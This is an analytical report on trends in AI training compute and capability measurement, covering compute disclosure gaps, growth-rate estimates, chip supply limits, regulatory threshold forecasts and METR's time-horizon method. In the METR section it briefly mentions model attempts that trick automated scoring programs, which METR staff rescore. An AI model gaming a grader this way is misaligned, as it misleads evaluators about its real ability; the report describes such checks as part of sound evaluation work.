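If the slope β is 1, the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and did not change the growth rate. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version becomes a factor of 2.3 on the new one, and a trend that doubled every six months would appear to double every five, even with the same models. Removing any one system left the slope between 1.13 and 1.28. Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, but random error in them would normally make the estimated slope too low, so the distortion could be larger.

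A second comparison shows how much the slope depends on the choice of scale. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. The logit slope is close to 1, which suggests a roughly constant shift between the tests, while the other two suggest that the tests spread models out very differently. Costa does not treat MMLU-Pro as another version of MMLU because its questions are different and require more demanding reasoning.

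These samples are too small to detect moderate distortions. Costa calculates that six or seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. To detect a 10% difference, analysts would need about 31 shared systems for the METR revision and 23 for MMLU, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Deliberately choosing systems from across the whole range of scores would reduce the number needed.

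Costa also measures how much the audit depends on METR, whose time-horizon programme supplied 73% of the quantitative results. Squaring each source's share and adding the squares gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is about as diverse as one with two equal sources, although 16 sources contributed. The sample has no second programme of similar size that could be used to check METR's tasks or curve fitting for errors.

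Costa did the audit alone and chose systems partly because they had the records that the planned analysis needed, which may explain why the table is so tidy. Costa lists four known systems that the sample omits and warns that the percentages describe only this sample. Another sample might contain more than seven systems with both figures, but it could hardly do much better for closed models from 2026, whose developers have published little about compute.

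### Why the gaps are not random

Whether a model has a public compute figure depends on its access policy, as the table shows, and on its release date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. Even relatively open companies now disclose less. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, when it was still among the three most transparent of the 13 companies scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between the last two editions. Some of that fall may come from new questions in the 2025 edition, but Wan and colleagues still found training compute to be among the topics on which companies disclose least.

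If only access policy and date affected whether a model's compute is known, the gaps would be missing at random in Rubin's sense, and an analyst could in principle correct for them using similar models with known compute. Costa's sample has no such models among closed releases from 2026, so the analyst would have to extrapolate from earlier years, when developers disclosed more and may have trained differently.

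Model size is probably a third influence, though nobody can check this directly without the missing figures. Parameter counts give some indirect evidence. Stanford HAI says reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the figures for several of their most resource-intensive models. It thinks the flat trend probably understates the real growth. Estimates of training compute, which do not always require the developer's cooperation, kept rising over the same period.

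Among frontier developers, the link between secrecy and size is much less clear. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the transparency index, yet its Grok 4 is the largest run on record. Transformer describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4, though their developers also keep their compute private, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The withheld figures are probably large compared with the database as a whole, because developers with big budgets withhold more. But they affect a trend in the largest run only if they exceed the biggest figure already on record, which they may not.

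### How hidden models bend the line

A small invented example shows what happens if the hidden models are the largest ones. Suppose two developers each release one model a year. The bigger run grows 5× per year, and the smaller one always uses a fifth as much compute. From year 4, the bigger developer stops giving any information from which outsiders could estimate its compute. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

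| Year | Bigger run | Smaller run | Largest run on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 625 | 125 | 125 |

A log-linear fit to the last column gives growth of 3.1× per year instead of the true 5×, and a doubling time of 7.4 months instead of 5.2. The fitted line reaches 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in year 7, about a thirteenth of the true 1.6 × 10²⁸.

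The slope is wrong because the bigger developer stopped disclosing partway through. If it had disclosed nothing from the start, the record would show the correct growth rate of 5× per year, but at a level five times too low. A forecaster would then date every threshold about a year late. The general decline in disclosure since 2024 is closer to the case in the table.

Imputation replaces each gap with a best guess. A more cautious analyst can calculate the trend twice, using the lowest values that the evidence allows and then the highest. Econometricians call this approach partial identification, and the two results are worst-case bounds. For a fitted line, they are simple to find. The slope is

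b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄) × yᵢ ÷ Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where yᵢ is the logarithm of compute in year tᵢ and t̄ is the average year. Years after the average have positive weights, so low values for late gaps give the lowest slope and high values give the highest. In the example, the lowest case is that nobody beat the public record in years 4 and 5, which gives 3.1× per year. For the highest, suppose that the supply of chips ruled out any run more than 25 times the size of the largest public one. That gives 8.1×. The bounds are wide, but they contain the true rate, and the only assumption behind them is the limit on chips.

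If Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are right, and no training run had used more compute than Grok 4's by July 2026, the largest run grew roughly 25-fold in the three and a third years after GPT-4's release, or about 2.6× per year.

The upper bound depends on chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If one of them had somehow used all of these for three months at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken

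4 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This limit is about 620 times GPT-4's compute and implies growth of 6.9× per year. Nobody believes such a run took place, but the figure is useful because readers can see how further assumptions lower it. If no company had more than half of these chips or used more than a quarter of its own on one run, the limit falls to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and growth to 3.7× per year. A longer run or chips added in early 2026 would raise the limit, and Google's limit would need a separate calculation.

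Epoch AI's own interval of 4× to 6× per year covers the top five language models since 2020, so the two ranges measure slightly different things. But an interval calculated from known models does not account for runs unknown to outsiders, and here the uncertainty from those runs is larger than the interval. Epoch AI already publishes a simple kind of bound in *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which in October 2024 listed 127 models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP and 94 more that probably did, without giving compute figures for the 94.

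### The case that the bias is small

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied how much compute contributes to progress in computer vision, using 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. They included only models whose papers reported enough to estimate compute. They acknowledged that heavy users of compute might report more often and might also use it more efficiently, which would make compute look more productive than it is, but they concluded that this problem was probably minor.

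Besiroglu and colleagues had several reasons to expect the bias to be small. Leading conferences required or encouraged authors to report their hardware. Most researchers used similar software, so utilisation was unlikely to vary much. The team also estimated compute by two methods, which let them include more models. Compute in their data varied by more than four orders of magnitude, far more than utilisation could.

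The last argument is easy to test for errors in the compute figures. When compute is the explanatory variable, random errors in its logarithm shrink the fitted slope by the factor

λ = V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute and E is the variance of the errors. If models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, V is 1.33. Errors within a factor of 3, Epoch AI's "Confident" grade, give E = 0.08 and λ = 0.94, so the slope is only 6% too low. Besiroglu and colleagues were right about their own data. Recent frontier models are a harder case. Spread evenly between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they have a V of only 0.24. With errors within a factor of 10, E is 0.37 and λ is 0.39, so the analyst would find well under half of the true effect.

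A wide range also partly protects against missing models. If the invented example covered sixteen years and the bigger run were hidden only in the last two, the fitted growth rate would fall from 5× to 4.7× per year, compared with 3.1× when the record covers only five years. The argument therefore still holds for the long history of AI compute, but it is weakest for the last few years, which forecasters rely on to judge whether growth is slowing.

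The argument about conferences has weakened the most over time. Conference checklists apply only to submitted papers, and developers of closed frontier models mostly announce them in other ways. In the vision data, the gaps were probably in individual papers, so a laboratory that left out its hardware in one paper may have reported it in the next. Now some developers withhold the figures for all their models. If one of them trains unusually efficiently, as Anthropic believes it does, there is no disclosed model from that developer to show it.

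Some researchers fill the gaps with outside estimates and check whether their results depend on them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes figures for large proprietary models from the website lifearchitect.ai, the only source its researchers could find, and repeats the analysis without them. More compute is the main source of frontier gains in both analyses. The repeat is a reasonable check on whether the website's numbers drive the result, but it can't show that the result holds for the large proprietary models, because it leaves them out.

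## Fitting and extending the compute trend

Published estimates of growth in training compute for leading models range from about 2× to more than 11× per year. Most analysts fitted a log-linear trend to overlapping sets of models. Their results differ mainly because they covered different years and counted different models as frontier models.

### Growth estimates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known early estimate, found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5× per year. The trend ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute.

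Growth soon fell below that rate. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a rise of about 550× in the 31 months between them. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) had argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to limit growth eventually, but thought it "a mistake to be confident" that the trend would stop in the short term.

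*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's analysis. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, or 4.4× per year.

Sevilla and colleagues used two outlier rules, both based on how far a model's log compute lay from the average of models published around the same time. They dropped any model more than two standard deviations below the average, which removed five systems, often from new areas such as poker. From late 2015, they also treated models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average as a separate "large-scale" group, whose compute doubled only every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3× per year. They had picked the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a cut-off that reproduced their choice. Lower cut-offs lengthened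 the doubling time only slightly, to 11.6 months at most.

Their data also explain most of the gap with OpenAI. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models from September 2012 to December 2017, nearly the same period as OpenAI's, and 4.5 months for the years after that. Yet a single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the earlier line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹. OpenAI's estimate was about right for its period, but the AlphaGo systems probably pulled up the end of the earlier line, and the many ordinary models that followed brought the average back down.

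The dataset from that paper grew into Epoch AI's database. By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010 and had replaced the standard-deviation rule with a running top ten. The old rule compared each model with its neighbours, so its results depended on how many small models the database included. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7× per year and the new one 5.3×. The length of the list matters much less, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15× and 5.44×.

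Epoch AI found that growth in frontier compute slowed to 4.2× per year after about 2018, although comparing the headline figures of 2.3× for large-scale models in 2022 and 5.3× for frontier models in 2024 could suggest that growth had sped up. The slowdown is to 3.3× if the analysis includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute simulating games to generate training data and which Epoch AI considers untypical of modern machine learning. Compute for all notable language models grew 9.5× per year from June 2017, because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Compute for the ten largest language models has grown about 5× per year since then.

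Epoch AI's current figure is also 5×, for the top five language models since 2020. Epoch AI has also narrowed its database's definition of a frontier model from the top ten to the top five. Its overview page still gave the top ten in July 2026, while its documentation from late November gives the top five and marks 138 of 3,731 models as frontier.

| Source | Sample | Period | Models counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
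|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems | 2012–2017 | Well known, high compute for their time | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 systems | 2010–2022 | All except low outliers | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 systems | 2015–2022 | At least 0.76 standard deviations above average | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Drawn from 333 estimates | 2010–2024 | Running top 10 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
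| Epoch AI, 2024 | Same, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | Running top 10 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models in its database | Since 2020 | Running top 5 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The change in cut-off should barely affect the growth rate, but it can affect how much of the growth is attributed to each source. Epoch AI attributed 48% of the growth among the top five to the number of chips, compared with 40% among the top ten. Filtering the database by its frontier label will also return a different set of models before and after the change.

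The 5× per year figure may contain little information about 2026. Epoch AI says that compute on the trend line has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5× per year, that takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would reach that level in autumn 2025. Either the line ends around then, or average growth over the whole period is closer to 4× per year.

### How errors move the line

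The simplest growth estimate uses two models, one at each end of the period:

g = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^(1/T)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the compute figures and T is the number of years between them. If the later figure is wrong by a factor of k, the estimate of g is wrong by a factor of k^(1/T). Suppose compute grew 5× per year for four years, a total rise of 625×. If the later figure is three times too low, the estimated rise is 208× and the estimated growth rate is 3.8× per year. If it is three times too high, the estimated rise is 1,875× and the estimated rate is 6.6× per year. Epoch AI allows for a factor-of-three error in its most reliable estimates.

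The forecast then starts from the wrong level and grows at the wrong rate. After three years, it is off by a factor of 3^(1 + 3/4), or 6.8, which is more than a year's growth.

Fitting a line through more models reduces the effect of a single error. With one model in each of five successive years, a threefold error in the last one gives an annual growth rate of 4.0× or 6.2×, depending on the direction of the error. If the same error affects the last two models, the result is 3.6× or 7.0×, which is worse than the two-point calculation. If it affects all five, the growth rate is correct and only the level is wrong. A shared error therefore distorts the growth rate when it is concentrated at one end of the line. This often happens in AI data, because analysts need the same few assumptions about chips, utilisation and benchmark scores for most of the recent closed models.

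Confidence intervals mostly miss errors that many compute estimates share. Epoch AI and Sevilla and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap. They resample the recorded models with replacement, fit the line again, and repeat this 1,000 times, then take the interval from the spread of the results. In each round, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2. They drew this number separately for each model, so the errors largely cancelled. A wrong assumption about utilisation that applied to every model from one generation of chips would not cancel.

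The bootstrap also treats each model as independent evidence. Successive frontier models aren't that independent, since developers reuse clusters and buy the same chips at the same time. If each model's distance from the line has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's, the variance of the slope is about three times what it would be if the models were independent. The interval should then be about 1.7 times as wide, so Epoch AI's 4× to 6× would become about 3.5× to 7×. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but zero seems less likely.

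The interval also assumes that a single straight line is correct. Epoch AI's interval for frontier growth between 2010 and 2024 is 4.9× to 5.7×, which excludes its own preferred estimate of 4.2× for the years after 2018. In Epoch AI's pre-GPT-3 backtest, the higher of the two rates, 6.9× for frontier models, had an interval of 5.9× to 8.0×, but growth since then has been slower than 5.9×.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

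OpenAI's GPT models once looked like the most regular series in the field, with each whole-number generation using about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a line to the five flagship GPT models and found growth of 10.9× per year, but with a wide interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. If the 100-fold pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

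OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases its argument on the split between pretraining and post-training, which is all later training, including reinforcement learning. Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training very productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pretraining compute to about a tenth and get the same performance. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match what used to take $200 million of pretraining.

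The amount of reinforcement learning is the least certain part of the comparison. For OpenAI's earlier o1 and o3 models, Epoch AI assumed that it used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If GPT-5's pretraining run was a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's, as in the illustration, reinforcement learning at 30% would bring GPT-5's total to about 13% of GPT-4.5's. To match GPT-4.5, reinforcement learning would have to use nine times as much compute as pretraining. If GPT-5's pretraining run was half the size of GPT-4.5's, an equal amount of reinforcement learning would be enough. That is more plausible, because one estimate that Epoch AI cites has compute for this kind of post-training growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right, but it depends on GPT-5 having a much smaller pretraining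 run than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI had several reasons to build a smaller model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, so it would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed them for experiments and to serve users. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time too, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of trial and error, which is slower and takes more compute on a large model, and it needs training tasks that take time to design. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

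GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, a clear case of compute as an endogenous choice. OpenAI's fleet, its competitors' coding scores and the state of reinforcement learning research all influenced the size of GPT-5, and a trend line includes none of these factors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

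Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5× per year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The trend in the largest runs continued because of models such as xAI's Grok 4, which did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Forecasters interested in the compute of the best model rather than the largest one should therefore expect a slower trend for this period.

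Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training would soon take up a large part of the compute budget, so developers could no longer multiply it without greatly increasing total compute. It also expected OpenAI to have far more chips soon. It said that shortages of good data or training tasks might still prevent the increase.

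OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The article describes 100,000 server racks, but each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, which would make 7.2 million GPUs, and no training run has used that many. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't count operations and have to estimate training compute from the hardware.

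Nvidia's Blackwell chips peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run took

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A one-month training run at 30% utilisation would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 165-day run at 50% would use 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4.5 was trained on at most about 100,000 chips that were 2.5 times slower than GPT-6 Astra's, so Astra used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if its run was much shorter. Epoch AI's prediction probably came true.

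That still leaves the largest runs below the 5× per year trend. Growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 to an estimated 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 is 2.8× per year, and the high estimate gives only 3.6×. This calculation uses just two points, one of them a guess, but average growth of 5× would have required a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

### Training runs and the supply of chips

Chip sales provide a separate check, because they show up in the record whether or not a developer discloses anything about a model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× per year since 2024. In Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)'s summary in *The Epoch Brief*, there is some evidence of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing at 2.5×, the total stock of chips will settle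 at the same growth rate. The compute of the largest run can be written as

C = F × s × T × u

where F is the computing power of all AI chips in the world, s is the share of it that the run uses, T is the length of the run and u is the utilisation. The yearly growth rates of these four factors multiply. If C grows 5×, F grows 2.5×, T grows 1.4× and utilisation stays the same, the share s has to grow by a factor of 5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.4), or 1.43 every year.

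Run length is likely to stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach its nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers a looser limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036. Once run length stops growing, the share has to double every year to keep C growing at 5×.

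A developer can raise that share by giving one run more of its own chips. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 40,000 to 100,000 chips, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, so the run took roughly 8% to 20% of the fleet. Starting from 20%, a share that doubles every year reaches the whole fleet in 2.3 years. In practice, the limit comes sooner because some chips serve users. If serving users takes 44% of OpenAI's compute, as one estimate in Transformer's article suggests, the run would need all of the remaining 56% after about a year and a half, leaving nothing for experiments.

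The developer can also buy a larger share of the world's chips, and this is happening now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that spending on compute grows 4× per year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× per year, so these rates imply that computing power grows about 6× and 4.5× per year. Both figures are rough because the spending covers more than training, and developers rent many of their chips at prices that may not track purchase costs. Still, they suggest that the leading developers could keep growing compute around 5× per year for a while without using a larger part of their own fleet for any run.

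Developers can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total for long. If a developer has a tenth of the world's chips and its fleet grows 6× per year while the total grows 2.5×, it would own every chip in under three years. Epoch AI expects that leading developers may take a much larger share of global compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. The trend could then continue only if production grew faster, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion per year.

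Epoch AI writes in *Trends in AI* that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. For training compute, that would require the largest run's share of world computing power to rise about 11-fold between late 2026 and late 2030, assuming that run length stops growing after 2027. A share of 3%, for example, would grow to about a third. This is possible if a few developers come to dominate the market or if governments get involved, but growth in training compute seems more likely to slow towards 2.5× per year before 2030.

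### How many models will cross legal thresholds

Regulators care about the number of large models as well as the size of the largest. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

They began with the total compute used for AI. Past training runs in Epoch AI's data suggested growth of 6.3× per year, while an analysis of chip supply by Dean (2024) suggested 3.4×. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight and got 4.1×. They then set aside part of the total for training released models, 40% at first and 30% from 2027. Dean's analysis had the share falling to 20% by the end of 2027, which they considered too aggressive. Finally, they spread the training compute over models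 of different sizes, using a regularity in data from 2017 to 2023: models ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute. The size of the largest run depends on its share of the year's training compute, which they drew at random from between 5% and 50%. They ran the model 1,000 times and reported the median and the 90% interval for the end of each year:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
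|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% interval. They consider this strong evidence for the forecast, but it is less convincing because they had fitted the model to data that included those years and some intervals were very wide. For example, the interval for the number of models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023 was 36 to 128.

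Kumar and Manning see a downward bias in their medians from using only notable models. The bias is small near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, and grows for models far below it. Their median forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, so the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will be far behind the frontier by then, and the count of models above it will be the most affected. Their intervals cover uncertainty about the forecasting model's parameters but not this selection effect. They suggest that readers can guard against it by looking at the upper end of the intervals, and they also tried a correction that gives smaller models more of the compute.

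Epoch AI's forecast from May 2025 starts from the largest training run instead. It multiplies hardware investment, performance per dollar and the length of the run, and in the median scenario the compute of the largest run grows 4.6× per year. It then places the other models below the largest one according to the historical distribution, and assumes that the number of notable models grows 18% per year. The median scenario gives about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80. The 80% interval around each scenario reflects only uncertainty in the inputs that are the same in every scenario, such as performance per dollar. Epoch AI warns that its counts are likely too low for thresholds well below the frontier, where the true number of published models could easily be four times higher.

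The two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, are close. But both use Epoch AI's notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be. Both also assume that developers keep making larger models at roughly the past rate. Epoch AI found a limit to this assumption when it added up the electricity that all its projected runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so it cut the investment figures.

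Developers' choices since then have probably lowered the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the database's bias makes the forecasts too low. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor. A regulator who corrected only for small models missing from the database would raise the forecasts for both thresholds. That makes sense at 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 10²⁶ the medians for 2026 could already be too high. Kumar and Manning's alternative, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far, is less affected because it rises more slowly if the largest runs grow more slowly than expected. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028.

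## How capability scores are produced and extended

Capability has no accepted unit like the FLOP for training compute, so anyone who wants to plot it over time must first construct one. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and Epoch AI's index uses its own point scale. Forecasters extend both much as they extend compute, by drawing a line through the best models of each period.

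### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks and 12 frontier models. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR measures each task's length in human time. It pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate.

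An AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. It works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results, until it finishes or reaches a token or time limit. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for attempts that tricked the program and rescore them.

For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

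p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with any other probability p is

t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimates time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.6. On a curve this shallow, the model should pass 82% of one-hour tasks and a third of 40-hour tasks, although the suite had no tasks that long.

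A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

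The last step is a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date. Its slope gives the doubling time.

### Which tasks and human times enter

METR uses only tasks that a program can score. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, draws on METR's own list of what this leaves out. No task involves working with other AI agents, and few require using a scarce resource sparingly or penalize mistakes heavily. METR has also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems fair for the length of the time horizon but too strong for its growth, because METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other domains. The horizons themselves differed greatly, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those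 for software.

The human times come only from successful attempts. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 METR note that METR ignored failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failures, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

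Random error in the human times has the opposite effect on the strongest models. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore disproportionately ones with overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of models that can pass them. Most of the longer tasks rely on estimates. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest had a measured human time.

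The suite also has few long tasks and, as of March, none over 30 hours, so the upper end of the curve depends heavily on its assumed shape. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

About 85% of METR's tasks are private, which protects against memorisation, but developers can still train models on similar tasks. Kwa points out that any task a program can mark can also be used for reinforcement learning, so evaluators who want to avoid overstating real ability would have to build more realistic tasks than developers do.

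A few tasks can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR excluded the public tasks and used only private ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, a set of five public machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every attempt, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never passed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at optimisation problems. That could well be true, but the 12-hour figure would still be a poor guide to the model's performance on other kinds of work.

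METR doesn't measure every model either. After an update in May 2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and METR warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### How far modelling choices move the result

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which METR later called a mistake. The penalty flattened every curve slightly and lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

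A strong model's few failures on very easy tasks can also make the fitted curve shallower, because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on those tasks. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper and dropped sooner on long tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

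METR then compared several ways of drawing the curve by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version that used the same steepness for all models gave the best predictions. METR's figures for that version imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly 30% below the published estimate.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
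|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% shorter for recent models |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 25–40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |
| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer |

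These effects overlap, so they cannot be added together. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its analysis choices. Its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, already include the uncertainty from task choice.

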